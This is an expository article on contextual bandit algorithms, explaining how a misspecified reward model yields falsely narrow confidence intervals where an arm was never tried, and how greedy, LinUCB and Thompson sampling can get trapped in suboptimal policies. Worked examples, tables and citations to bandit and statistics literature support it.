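# Misspecified reward models in contextual bandits: false certainty where an arm was never tried, and why the algorithm may never learn the best policy

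## What is a contextual bandit, and what does its reward model do?

A contextual bandit is a decision problem that repeats over many rounds. In each round, an algorithm sees some information about the current case, picks one of several actions, and receives a reward that depends on both the case and the action. It aims to collect as much reward as possible while still learning which action suits which case. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to spend money on some bad ones to find out which pays best. Websites use contextual bandit algorithms to choose news stories and advertisements, and medical researchers use them to decide when phone apps send prompts.

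Most of these algorithms contain a reward model, a function that uses past rounds to predict how much reward each action would bring in each case. This function may have the wrong form, such as a straight line when the true relationship is a step. The model can then assign high certainty to its predictions for an action in cases where the algorithm never tried it, and the algorithm may permanently avoid the action in those cases.

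### A health app as a bandit

LowSalt4Life 2 is a clinical trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe the bandit algorithm that times the notifications for one group of participants in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the phone sends the algorithm the day, the time of day, the weather, the participant's current situation (such as shopping or working out) and whether she has opened the app in the past week. The algorithm then either sends a notification or sends nothing. The reward is 1 if she opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The researchers cared about salt intake, but a phone cannot observe what somebody eats, so they used app openings as a proxy.

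What the algorithm observes before it acts is the context, written x. Each of the K available actions is an arm, so here K = 2. A policy is a rule that assigns an arm, or a probability for each arm, to every context: "notify on weekends only" is a policy. Write μ(x, a) for the mean reward of arm a in context x, which in this trial is the probability that the participant opens the app. The best policy picks the arm with the highest μ in every context. Regret is the reward lost against that policy, added up over rounds t = 1 to T:

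R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(xₜ, a) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ]

where xₜ is the context in round t and aₜ is the arm the algorithm chose.

How fast regret grows matters more than its size at any one moment. Suppose an algorithm settles permanently on the wrong arm in one context out of five, and that this lowers the chance of an app opening by 0.1 in that context. It loses 0.02 per round on average, so its regret is 2 after 100 rounds and 20,000 after a million. This is linear regret. An algorithm whose regret after T rounds is √T does worse at first, with a regret of 10 after 100 rounds, but after a million rounds its regret is only 1,000 and its average loss per round has fallen to 0.001. Regret that grows more slowly than T is sublinear, and the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

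Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, say the standard first-order test is whether an algorithm's regret grows linearly over time (failure) or sublinearly (success). The test is coarse because the two curves in the example cross only at round 2,500, and a small trial may end before then.

### The algorithm makes its own data

The algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it chose. If it sends a notification and the participant opens the app, nobody learns whether she would have opened it without the notification. So the algorithm's choices determine which rewards it learns from. Guo and Xu (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* that the recorded observations are not independent, because each choice depends on everything that came before it. This is true even if the contexts and the rewards that each arm would give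 are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

The gap in the data also makes algorithms hard to compare. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested new algorithms on recorded traffic from the Yahoo front page. The test could use only the rounds in which the new algorithm picked the article that the site had shown. When the site chose at random from K articles, that was one round in K on average.

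### Why the algorithm needs a model

An algorithm could do without a reward model if it ran a separate bandit for every context. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a regret bound of order √(K·T·N·ln T) for this approach, where N is the number of contexts. That is acceptable for three or four contexts. In the salt trial, even if each of the five context variables had only two levels, there would be 32 contexts and 64 pairs of context and arm. The researchers expected each participant to visit a store or restaurant two to four times a week, so eight weeks would bring 16 to 32 observations per person, leaving at least half of the 64 pairs with none. Continuous variables make the problem worse. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that a doctor may never see exactly the same history and symptoms twice.

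If contexts rarely recur, what the algorithm learns from trying an arm in one context is useful only when it helps predict that arm's reward in another. Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2017) argue in *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* that this is why contextual bandits are so sensitive to how they estimate rewards. For example, a model with one coefficient for "weekend" and one for "morning" can use data from weekend afternoons and weekday mornings to predict the effect of a notification on a weekend morning, even if the app has never sent one then. This prediction is an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on whether the two effects are actually additive.

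Sometimes people write rules by hand for applying data from one context to another. Gonzalez and colleagues discuss a study that starts in summer and has no data for cold weather when the first cold day arrives. One of their rules is to treat "cold" as "cool" until cold-weather data comes in.

There is also a choice about how the arm enters the model. Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BFTS*, list the options:

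- fit K separate functions, each to the rounds in which the algorithm chose that arm;
- fit one joint function whose inputs are the context and an indicator of the arm;
- fit one joint function to a long vector with a block for every arm, where the context fills the block of the chosen arm and the rest is zero.

For a linear model with the usual ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients a little towards zero, the block version is the K separate fits written as one. Li and colleagues also use a hybrid, in which some coefficients are shared across arms and others are specific to each arm.

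If each arm has its own model, the prediction for an arm in a new context depends only on that arm's rewards in other contexts. A joint model can also use data from the other arms, which speeds up learning if the arms behave alike but spreads errors if they do not. A joint linear model is especially rigid if it includes an indicator for each arm but no interactions between arm and context. Each indicator shifts the prediction by the same amount in every context, so the same arm always has the highest predicted reward.

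### Four rules for choosing an arm

A reward model predicts rewards, and the algorithm needs a rule that turns those predictions into choices. For example, in one context the model might predict a reward of 0.30 for sending a notification, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For sending no notification, it might predict 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.10 because the algorithm has rarely tried it.

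The greedy rule picks the arm with the highest prediction, so it sends the notification. In the version that Slivkins and colleagues study, the algorithm starts with some warm-up data, refits the model by least squares every round and never explores on purpose. In their standard example of failure, which has no contexts, the best arm returns 0 on its single initial trial and another arm returns 1, so the greedy rule never tries the best arm again.

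Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the greedy rule. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, it withholds the notification in this context 5% of the time.

An upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction and picks the highest total. If the bonus is one standard deviation, the notification scores 0.32 and its absence 0.35, so the rule withholds the notification. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced, is the best-known case for linear models. Its score for arm a in context x is

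x′θₐ + α·√(x′Aₐ⁻¹x)

Here θₐ holds the fitted coefficients for arm a, so the first term is the prediction. The matrix Aₐ is the identity matrix plus the sum of xx′ over all past rounds in which the algorithm chose arm a. The square root is large for contexts unlike those in which the arm was chosen, and it shrinks as the arm is chosen more often. It depends only on the contexts, not on the rewards. The constant α sets the weight on this uncertainty. Li and colleagues show that with α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) the true mean lies within the bonus of the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ, but they assume that the true mean is linear in x and that past rewards are independent given their contexts. On more than 33 million recorded Yahoo events, LinUCB received 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

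Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible reward model at random from the current posterior distribution and acts greedily on it. In the example, if the two predictions have independent normal distributions, the draw favours withholding the notification about 31% of the time. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyses a linear version that draws the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the ridge estimate. It proves that regret grows no faster than d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of context features. The proof requires the mean reward to be linear, but does not require the noise in the rewards to be normal.

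An arm's propensity is the probability that the algorithm chooses it in a given context. For withholding the notification, the four rules gave propensities of 0, 0.05, 1 and about 0.31. Overlap holds when every arm has a propensity above zero in every context. The greedy and upper confidence bound rules violate overlap because, apart from ties, their propensities are always zero or one. Thompson sampling with a normal posterior satisfies it in theory, but a propensity can become so small that the algorithm almost never chooses the arm. The salt trial ensured overlap for the first two months by sending notifications with probability 0.8 in every context. The learning algorithm then took over, with a probability cap of 0.95 that preserved some exploration.

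### When the model is wrong

The guarantees for LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling depend on realizability, the assumption that the true mean reward function μ belongs to the class of models the algorithm fits. Misspecification means that no model in the class equals μ.

Guo and Xu name several ways a reward model can come to be misspecified. Often nobody knows the true form of the reward function. Deng and colleagues note that linear models are standard in mobile health, although human behaviour is rarely linear and often has thresholds and interactions. Researchers may also simplify the model on purpose, to keep the estimates stable or the computation manageable. Gonzalez and colleagues tried a model with all pairwise interactions, and a single simulation took more than 14 days even with parallel computing.

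Noisy or missing covariates can also make a reward model misspecified. In an earlier version of their paper, Guo and Xu (2025) give an example in which the reward is exactly linear in some true covariates S, but the algorithm sees only X, which is S plus measurement error. The mean reward given X then depends on the average of S among cases with that X. This average is linear in X for normal distributions, but not in general, so a model that is linear in X can be misspecified even though the reward is linear in S.

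An algorithm with a misspecified reward model can still choose well, because its choice depends only on which arm ranks highest. Bad choices can arise in two ways, which need different remedies.

In the first case, the class contains no model that yields the best policy. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated this with a "Simple" algorithm, whose model assumes that a notification has the same effect in all contexts within a study period. In one setting, the true effect varied by context. A notification sent on a weekday, in the daytime, to someone who had not opened the app recently tended to lower the odds that they would open it. Weekends, night-time and recent use each raised the effect. The best policy therefore sends notifications only in some contexts, which the Simple model cannot express. Its regret was far higher than that of the two richer models. More exploration cannot fix this, because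 only a richer class contains the best policy.

Yet in another setting the same model had the lowest average regret of the three. It was also misspecified there, because it left out interactions between context variables. But those interactions did not change the effect of a notification, and the model had fewer coefficients to learn.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also covers a kind of regret that compares the algorithm only with the best policy in a fixed class. That measure can hide this first failure, because an algorithm can do well by it and still earn less reward in every round than the best policy overall.

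In the second failure, the class contains a model that yields the best policy, but the algorithm does not find or keep it. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, construct a case with one context variable x, uniform between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 above it. Arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5 everywhere. The best linear approximation is the linear model closest to the truth in mean squared error when arms are assigned uniformly at random. Here it is −0.25 + 1.5x for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. The two lines cross at x = 0.5, where the best arm changes, so this model yields the best policy even though it is wrong.

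Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran LinUCB on this case, updating it after every 100 observations. Within a few hundred observations, the fitted lines were close to the best linear approximation and regret per round was small, but then regret rose again. Because the algorithm was following a nearly perfect policy, it collected data on arm 1 almost only in contexts above 0.5, where the reward is always about 1, and the fitted line moved away from the one that had worked. If all the data came from the best policy, the fit for arm 1 would be a flat line at 1. A greedy algorithm using that fit would choose arm 1 in every context and lose 0.25 per round on average, the same as tossing a coin between the two arms.

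## Why can a model be certain about cases where an arm was never tried?

The flat line at 1 in that example would have a narrow confidence interval in every context, including the lower half, where the best policy never tries arm 1. Confidence intervals for a linear model assume that the truth is a straight line, so they measure only how precisely the data locate that line.

### The standard error of a linear prediction

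Suppose an arm has n logged trials with contexts x₁, …, xₙ, and that the rewards follow

rᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + εᵢ

where the εᵢ are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write x̄ for the average context, r̄ for the average reward and s² for the variance of the contexts. The least-squares line passes through the point (x̄, r̄), so its prediction at a new context x is

f̂(x) = r̄ + β̂₁(x − x̄)

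Noise shifts the average reward, which has variance σ²/n, and it tilts the slope, which has variance σ²/(n·s²). These two errors are uncorrelated, and a tilt moves the prediction in proportion to the distance from x̄. Adding the variances and taking the square root gives the standard error:

se(x) = (σ/√n)·√(1 + (x − x̄)²/s²)

The standard error depends on the noise, the number of trials and the contexts of those trials. It grows with distance from the data, because a small error in the slope causes a larger prediction error further out. But its formula has no term for the possibility that the true function is curved. And since √n divides the whole expression, the standard error shrinks to zero at every x, however far from the data, as the number of trials in the same contexts grows.

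With several features the standard error becomes σ·√(x′(X′X)⁻¹x), where each row of X is the context of one trial. LinUCB's bonus is the same expression with the identity matrix added to X′X and α in place of σ. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, call the usual standard error "model-trusting". It is justified only if the mean is linear and the noise has the same variance in all contexts.

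### A worked example with two arms

Suppose the context x is uniform on [0, 1]. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B's mean reward falls linearly from 0.6 at x = 0 to 0.2 at x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1.0 at x = 1. The reward model fits a separate straight line to each arm. The log contains 1,000 trials of arm B, spread evenly over [0, 0.5], with reward noise of standard deviation 0.5. Such a log could come from a pilot study that offered B only to cases in the lower half.

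Over the logged range B's mean really is a straight line, so the fit will land close to 0.6 − 0.8x. Take it as exact. Here x̄ = 0.25 and s² = 0.5²/12 ≈ 0.0208, so at x = 1 the ratio (x − x̄)²/s² is 27 and

se(1) = (0.5/√1000)·√28 ≈ 0.084

The prediction at x = 1 is −0.2, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to −0.04. The true mean is 1.0, more than 14 standard errors above the prediction.

| Context x | True mean of B | Predicted mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
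|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.057 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.084 | −0.36 to −0.04 |

More trials of the same kind narrow the interval around the wrong value. At x = 1, the interval already excludes the true value after about 20 trials, and after about 55 its upper end is below 0.5, arm A's reward. With 100,000 trials, it runs from −0.22 to −0.18.

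B is actually the better arm below x = 0.125 and above x = 0.6875, but the fitted line puts B ahead only below 0.125. LinUCB's bonus is too small to correct this. With δ = 0.05 (α of about 2.36), B's score at x = 1 is 0.22. An algorithm that keeps avoiding B above 0.6875 loses about 0.08 per round on average.

### Why checks of fit cannot find the error

Plotting the residuals, predicting held-out trials, or testing an added squared term would not reveal the model's error, because the truth and the fitted line coincide on [0, 0.5], where every logged trial of B lies. The log therefore has the same probability distribution as it would if B's mean were 0.6 − 0.8x all the way to 1, and so does any statistic computed from it. A test that wrongly rejects the linear model 5% of the time when the line is right everywhere will also reject it 5% of the time here. The squared error on held-out trials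 would settle near 0.25, the variance of the noise, and no model could do better.

In this example, B's mean bends exactly where the data end. Trials past the bend might reveal the misspecification. If the 1,000 trials extended to x = 0.6, and the analyst happened to test for a bend at 0.5, a test at the 5% level would detect it about 78% of the time. If the trials covered all of [0, 1], the estimated bend would be about 11 standard errors from zero. So checks of fit work, but only for contexts in which the log has trials.

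Buja and colleagues point out that a linear model looks better specified over a narrow range of contexts, because a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve quite well. They also note that in models with many regressors, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like. Narrow ranges are hard to avoid in a bandit, because an algorithm that learns will confine each arm to the contexts where it seems best. In the step-function example from the previous section, the flat line fitted to the best policy's data would also pass every check.

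### Posteriors and the bootstrap share the fault

Bayesian methods express uncertainty as a posterior distribution over only the parameters of the assumed model. With a flat prior on the intercept and slope and a known σ, the posterior for B's mean at x = 1 is normal with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.084. These are the same numbers as before, because every draw from the posterior is a straight line. A Thompson sampling algorithm would draw a value above 0.5 about 3 times in 10¹⁷.

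The false certainty comes from giving a bend at 0.5 a prior probability of zero. If a Bayesian allowed for a bend there, the 1,000 trials would not change its probability, because the log is equally probable with and without it. The posterior at x = 1 would therefore stay wide.

A richer prior can still be wrong. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over whole curves, but this prior usually assumes something about how quickly the curves vary. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) reports a simulation in which a standard algorithm with a misspecified prior searched for the minimum of a function. Its confidence bands were inaccurate, and it kept sampling near x = 10 and missed the minimum near x = −3.

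Instead of using a posterior, the bootstrap repeatedly resamples trials from the log with replacement, refits the model to each resample, and measures how much the predictions vary. In the two-arm example, every resample contains only contexts below 0.5 and every refit is a straight line, so the predictions at x = 1 again have a standard deviation of about 0.084. Dimakopoulou and colleagues build their bandit algorithms on bootstrapped regressions. They note that the estimated variance may understate the true variance if the model is misspecified, but they use the bootstrap anyway for simplicity.

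The sandwich estimator corrects standard errors when the model is wrong. It uses each trial's own squared residual in place of a single noise variance. When Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness on six features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. But the correction addresses only uncertainty about the best-fitting line for contexts like those in the data. For arm B it would again give about 0.084, because B's mean follows a straight line and its noise is constant over the logged range.

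Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that most methods for estimating model uncertainty leave out bias. The expected error of a prediction splits into noise, variance (how much the fit would change with other data or another random start) and bias (how far the average fit is from the truth). Posteriors, ensembles and the bootstrap estimate parts of the variance but not the bias, which can't be measured without knowing the truth.

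Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of ten neural networks and a curve that oscillates quickly at one end. The networks missed the oscillations but made similar predictions there, so the estimated model uncertainty was low. The estimated noise was too high because it included the networks' error. The networks were flexible enough to represent the curve, but regularisation, the pull towards simpler fits, kept them from learning it. So a method can understate its uncertainty even if realizability holds. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds.

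### The fitted line depends on where the algorithm tried the arm

If a policy π assigns arm a with probability π(a | x) in context x, then with enough data the least-squares coefficients for that arm approach the θ that minimises

E[ π(a | x)·(μ(x, a) − x′θ)² ]

where x includes a constant 1 for the intercept. When μ is linear, one θ makes the squared term zero in every context, and the factor π(a | x) makes no difference. When μ is not linear, every line is wrong somewhere, and the fit is most accurate where the policy chose the arm often. Guo and Xu show that an unweighted fit to bandit data therefore depends on the policy that collected the data, and that it need not approach the best linear approximation for the whole population of contexts. Dividing each term by its propensity cancels the factor π(a | x), but that is impossible where the propensity is zero.

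For arm B, the limiting line looks completely different depending on where the trials fall:

| Trials of B spread evenly over | Fitted line | Prediction at x = 0 (truth 0.6) | Prediction at x = 1 (truth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.6 − 0.8x | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| [0, 1] | 0.3 + 0.4x | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.6 + 1.6x | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Each of these lines would have its own narrow intervals. The intervals can be wrong even when the trials cover the whole range. With 1,000 trials over [0, 1], the interval at x = 1 runs from about 0.63 to 0.77 and misses the true mean of 1.0. But the line is then never off by more than 0.3, and a test would easily detect the bend.

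Buja and colleagues state the general result that, among data distributions with the same mean function, the best linear coefficients depend on the distribution of contexts if and only if the mean function is nonlinear. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can thus produce different coefficients even if neither contains a mistake. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), proposes this dependence as the definition of misspecification. Most statistical work takes the distribution of contexts as given, but a bandit algorithm changes the distribution of contexts in each arm's data every time it updates its policy.

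### A tiny average error can still mislead

In an appendix, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a family of two-arm problems in which a nearly correct model is still far from safe. Contexts are again uniform between 0 and 1. Arm 1's mean reward is 0.1 for contexts up to 1 − w and 1 above that, where w is at most 0.05. Arm 2's mean reward is a straight line that starts at 1 and slopes down to meet arm 1's best linear approximation at x = 1 − w. With w = 0.05, the two lines meet at a height of about 0.26.

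The best linear approximation then leads to the best policy, which plays arm 2 for contexts up to 1 − w and arm 1 in the slice. The approximation's mean squared error, averaged over contexts and arms, is at most w/2, so shrinking w toward 0 makes the error arbitrarily small.

If the best policy collects the data, every trial of arm 1 falls in the slice, where the mean is 1, so the fitted line for arm 1 is flat at 1. Arm 2's line is below 1 everywhere, so the fitted model picks arm 1 in every context. Always picking arm 1 loses at least 0.4275 per round compared with the best policy.

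The intervals widen with distance from the slice. For w = 0.05, the standard error at x = 0 is about 68 times as large as at the centre of the slice, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, then after 10,000 trials of arm 1 the interval at x = 0 runs from 0.34 to 1.66, which excludes the true mean of 0.1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that LinUCB's intervals tighten around the bad line, and that the posterior of linear Thompson sampling also concentrates on it.

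The average error is small because the model's large errors are confined to a small share of contexts. All of arm 1's data come from those contexts. The construction assumes that the best policy supplies the data, so it does not by itself show how an algorithm would behave over a full run. The fitted line is too high for arm 1, whereas in the two-arm example it was too low for arm B. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) argue that another algorithm, FALCON+, behaves erratically because it too ignores misspecification and so misjudges its uncertainty, especially where it extrapolates heavily.

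### What an honest interval would need

Statisticians call a confidence interval honest if it covers the truth at the stated rate for every function in a stated class, including the least favourable one. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, describe how to build one. The analyst works out the worst-case bias, which is the largest gap between the average prediction and the truth that the class permits, and adds it to the usual margin:

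prediction ± (worst-case bias + 1.96·se)

A somewhat shorter interval is also honest, because the bias cannot be large in both directions at once. For a common type of regression that fits a line only to nearby data, the correction is small, replacing 1.96 with 2.18, but it is large far from the data.

An analyst could accept arm B's fitted line up to x = 0.5 but allow the slope beyond that point to differ from the line's by as much as D. Arm B's true value at x = 1 could then lie up to 0.5·D from the line. The ordinary interval corresponds to D = 0. The actual change in slope is 2.4, from −0.8 to 1.6, and with D = 2.4 the interval runs from about −1.56 to 1.16, which contains both the true value and arm A's 0.5. Any D above about 1.07 would be enough to leave open which arm is better at x = 1.

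The bound D cannot be determined from B's log. Armstrong and Kolesár cite impossibility results showing that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the bound from the data and keep its coverage over the whole class, and that a method that seems to need no bound uses one implicitly. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) adds that estimating the bound from the same outcomes breaks the guarantee, as does substituting an uncalibrated posterior interval. The bound has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as how sharply people's responses could plausibly change with age or dose.

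The amount of curvature an analysis allows can decide its conclusion. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study that had found that helping counties apply for funding from Head Start, a US early-childhood programme, had a large effect on child mortality. When they allowed the true function to curve, the uncertainty was much larger than the original study had reported, unless they assumed that the function was almost straight.

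Bandit theory has its own version of the bound. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) assumes that the mean reward stays within ε of some linear function of d features, and limits the prediction error to

2ε√d + √((4d/m)·ln(1/α))

where m grows with the number of trials and α is the chance that noise breaks the limit. The second term vanishes with more data and the first does not. For arm B, ε is 0.3, since the line 0.3 + 0.4x is never further than that from the truth, and with d = 2 the first term is about 0.85. Yet the line from the log is off by 1.2 at x = 1. There is no contradiction, because the limit holds for an algorithm that deliberately spreads its trials across the feature space, and B's log covers only half of it.

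*Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) shows that if the bias bound does not shrink as the sample grows, no honest test can reliably reject values within twice that bound of the true value. For arm B with D = 2.4, twice the bound is 2.4 in either direction, which is more than the range of mean rewards in the example. Even with unlimited trials below x = 0.5, the honest interval at x = 1 would run from −1.4 to 1.0, and only trials of B at higher x could narrow it.

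## Why does the algorithm never correct the error?

A few trials of arm B at high x would show that B's fitted line is wrong, but the algorithm uses that line to decide where to try B. At x = 1 the line predicts a reward of −0.2 for B, and A gives 0.5, so the algorithm chooses A. It then observes only A's reward, so when it refits B's line, it has no new data for B at high x and the prediction there stays the same. The next time x is near 1, the algorithm chooses A again.

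This feedback loop preserves only predictions that are too low, because the algorithm never tries an arm that the model underrates and so never observes the rewards that would correct the prediction. If the model overrates an arm, the algorithm chooses it, receives less than predicted and lowers the prediction, although refitting a model of the wrong form may create a new error in other contexts.

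### Arm B after a million rounds

In the two-arm example, a greedy algorithm chooses B only when x is below 0.125, which happens in one round in eight. B's true mean in that range is 0.6 − 0.8x, so every new batch of rewards agrees with the line. After a million rounds, the algorithm has about 125,000 new trials of B, all supporting a prediction that is wrong by 1.2 at x = 1.

With α = 2.36, LinUCB's bonus at first extends the range in which it tries B to about x = 0.22, and the range then shrinks back towards 0.125. But B's mean reward is linear up to x = 0.5, so these extra trials also fit the line. At x = 1, the gap between A's reward and the reward predicted for B is 0.7, or about 8.4 standard errors. LinUCB would try B there only if its bonus exceeded this gap, which requires an α of a little over 4. With α = 5, it would try B at x = 1 immediately, though not if the log held 2,000 trials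 instead of 1,000.

The required bonus also grows as the algorithm runs. The table assumes that the new trials of B fall evenly between 0 and 0.125.

| Rounds since the log | Trials of B in total | Standard error at x = 1 | Standard errors needed to try B at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.084 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 2,250 | 0.067 | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | 13,500 | 0.055 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 126,000 | 0.032 | 22 |

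Some upper confidence bound rules slowly raise the multiplier on the standard error, for example in proportion to √(2 ln t) after t rounds. In a bandit without contexts, this ensures the algorithm eventually returns to a neglected arm, because the arm's standard error stays fixed while the multiplier grows. It doesn't help here because the algorithm keeps choosing B at low x, and the linear model uses those trials to estimate B's reward at x = 1. After a million rounds, √(2 ln t) is only 5.3, far short of 22.

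The loss comes from contexts between 0.6875 and 1, where B's advantage over A rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. Averaged over all contexts, it is

½ × 0.3125 × 0.5 ≈ 0.078 per round

so regret reaches about 78,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. The best policy earns 0.084 per round more than always choosing A. The trapped algorithm earns only 0.006 more, about 7% of the available gain.

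### A correct model can be trapped too

The loop can occur even when the model is correctly specified. Suppose there are two arms and no contexts, the true mean rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The algorithm considers two possible reward functions, the true one and another with means 0.5 and 0.2. It tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the higher mean under whichever function fits its data better.

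Both functions give arm 1 a mean of 0.5, so only rewards from arm 2 can show which function is right. If arm 2's single trial returns less than 0.5, the false function fits better and the algorithm chooses arm 1. This happens with a probability of about 0.38. Further trials of arm 1 don't change which function fits better, so the algorithm chooses arm 1 forever and loses an average of 0.3 per round. Its expected loss is therefore 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.11 per round.

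Slivkins and colleagues call a function like the false one a decoy. They assume realizability. In a contextual bandit, let F be the class of reward functions that the algorithm considers and f\* the true one. A decoy is another function in F with two properties:

- its best policy is not the best policy under f\*;
- in every context, it gives the arm which that policy chooses the same mean reward as f\* does.

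An algorithm that follows the decoy's best policy therefore sees exactly the average rewards that the decoy predicts.

Their second definition describes problems without this trap. A suboptimal policy is self-identifiable if knowing its mean reward in every context is enough to prove it suboptimal, given that the true reward function is in F. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal policies are, which is equivalent to having no decoy. For instance, if the two arms' means added up to 1.3 in every model in F, the algorithm above could infer from arm 1's mean of 0.5 that arm 2's mean is 0.8.

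Slivkins and colleagues prove that these definitions decide whether the greedy algorithm succeeds when the numbers of contexts, arms and functions are finite. If the problem is self-identifiable, then for any warm-up data

E[R(t)] ≤ T₀ + ((XK/Γ)²/p₀)·O(log t)

where T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds, X the number of contexts, K the number of arms and p₀ the probability of the rarest context. Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between f\* and any other function in F, over all contexts and arms. If the problem has a decoy and the warm-up consists of one trial of every arm in every context, then

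E[R(t)] ≥ (t − T₀)·p·Δ

where Δ is the loss per round of the decoy's best policy and p > 0 is the probability that the algorithm follows that policy for ever. Regret is thus logarithmic in the first case and linear in the second.

The proof is easiest to follow without contexts. In a self-identifiable problem, each time the greedy algorithm plays a suboptimal arm, it learns more about that arm's mean. After enough plays, any function with the wrong mean for that arm fits the data worse than f\*. The functions that fit at least as well as f\* therefore all have the right mean for the arm, and self-identifiability implies that the arm is suboptimal under all of them, so the algorithm stops choosing it.

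The linear lower bound requires two events to occur together. The other arms' warm-up rewards must by chance resemble the decoy's predictions, and the decoy arm's running average must stay close to its true mean in every later round. The decoy then always fits best. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they involve different arms' rewards.

The theorem gives little information about how often greedy algorithms get trapped. "Failure" means linear expected regret for some warm-up data, and the guaranteed value of p can be extremely small. Without contexts, the lower bound on p is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), which approaches zero as the functions become harder to tell apart. The 0.38 in the small example is large because a single noisy trial decides the outcome.

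How common decoys are depends on the class. Linear models often have none if contexts are varied enough. But Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where F contains every function that obeys a limit on how fast rewards can change between similar contexts and arms. To build a decoy, they keep the true rewards along a suboptimal policy and make all other rewards drop from those values as fast as the limit allows.

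Arm B's fitted line would also be a decoy if the model were correct. Suppose the algorithm's class allowed B's mean to bend at x = 0.5. The class would then contain both the truth and the straight line 0.6 − 0.8x. The line's best policy chooses B below 0.125 and A elsewhere, and at every x this policy has the same expected reward under the line as under the truth. Since the log contains no trials beyond the bend, all slopes there fit it equally well. A ridge penalty would select the slope that gives no bend, so a greedy algorithm with the correct model would get stuck on the same policy as one with the wrong model.

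### Incomplete learning in control and pricing

Economists and control theorists studied the loop before it appeared in work on contextual bandits. They usually call the greedy rule "certainty equivalence" because the decision-maker estimates the unknown parameters and then acts as if the estimates were exact.

Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated this rule in a linear model with two unknown parameters, and their results suggested that it converges to the truth. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved that conjecture with a counterexample. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, describe the setting as one in which the decision-maker tries to steer an outcome to a fixed target. In the counterexample,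 the decisions can converge to the edge of the permitted range even though the best decision lies elsewhere. Den Boer and Zwart also show that a seller who always charges the price that looks best may never learn the best price.

The name "incomplete learning" comes from the economist Michael Rothschild. According to *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2018), he showed in 1974 that even an optimal Bayesian policy may fail to identify the best arm if it discounts future rewards. Stopping early can be rational in that case because the discounted future benefit of an experiment can be smaller than the immediate reward it gives up, but the greedy rule stops without comparing the two.

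Keskin and Zeevi give an example with a single unknown number θ. The decision-maker picks x, observes θx plus noise, and next time picks x = θ̂ − 1, where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of θ. If θ̂ is 1, the next x is 0, so the outcome is pure noise, the estimate does not change, and x stays at 0 for ever. Estimates close to 1 are almost as bad, because they lead to small values of x, which carry little information about θ. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs with a true θ of 2.5, the estimate converged to 1 and was still there after 30,000 rounds. Keskin and Zeevi prove that either the sum of all past x² grows without limit and the estimate converges to the truth, or the sum stays finite and the estimate converges to 1.

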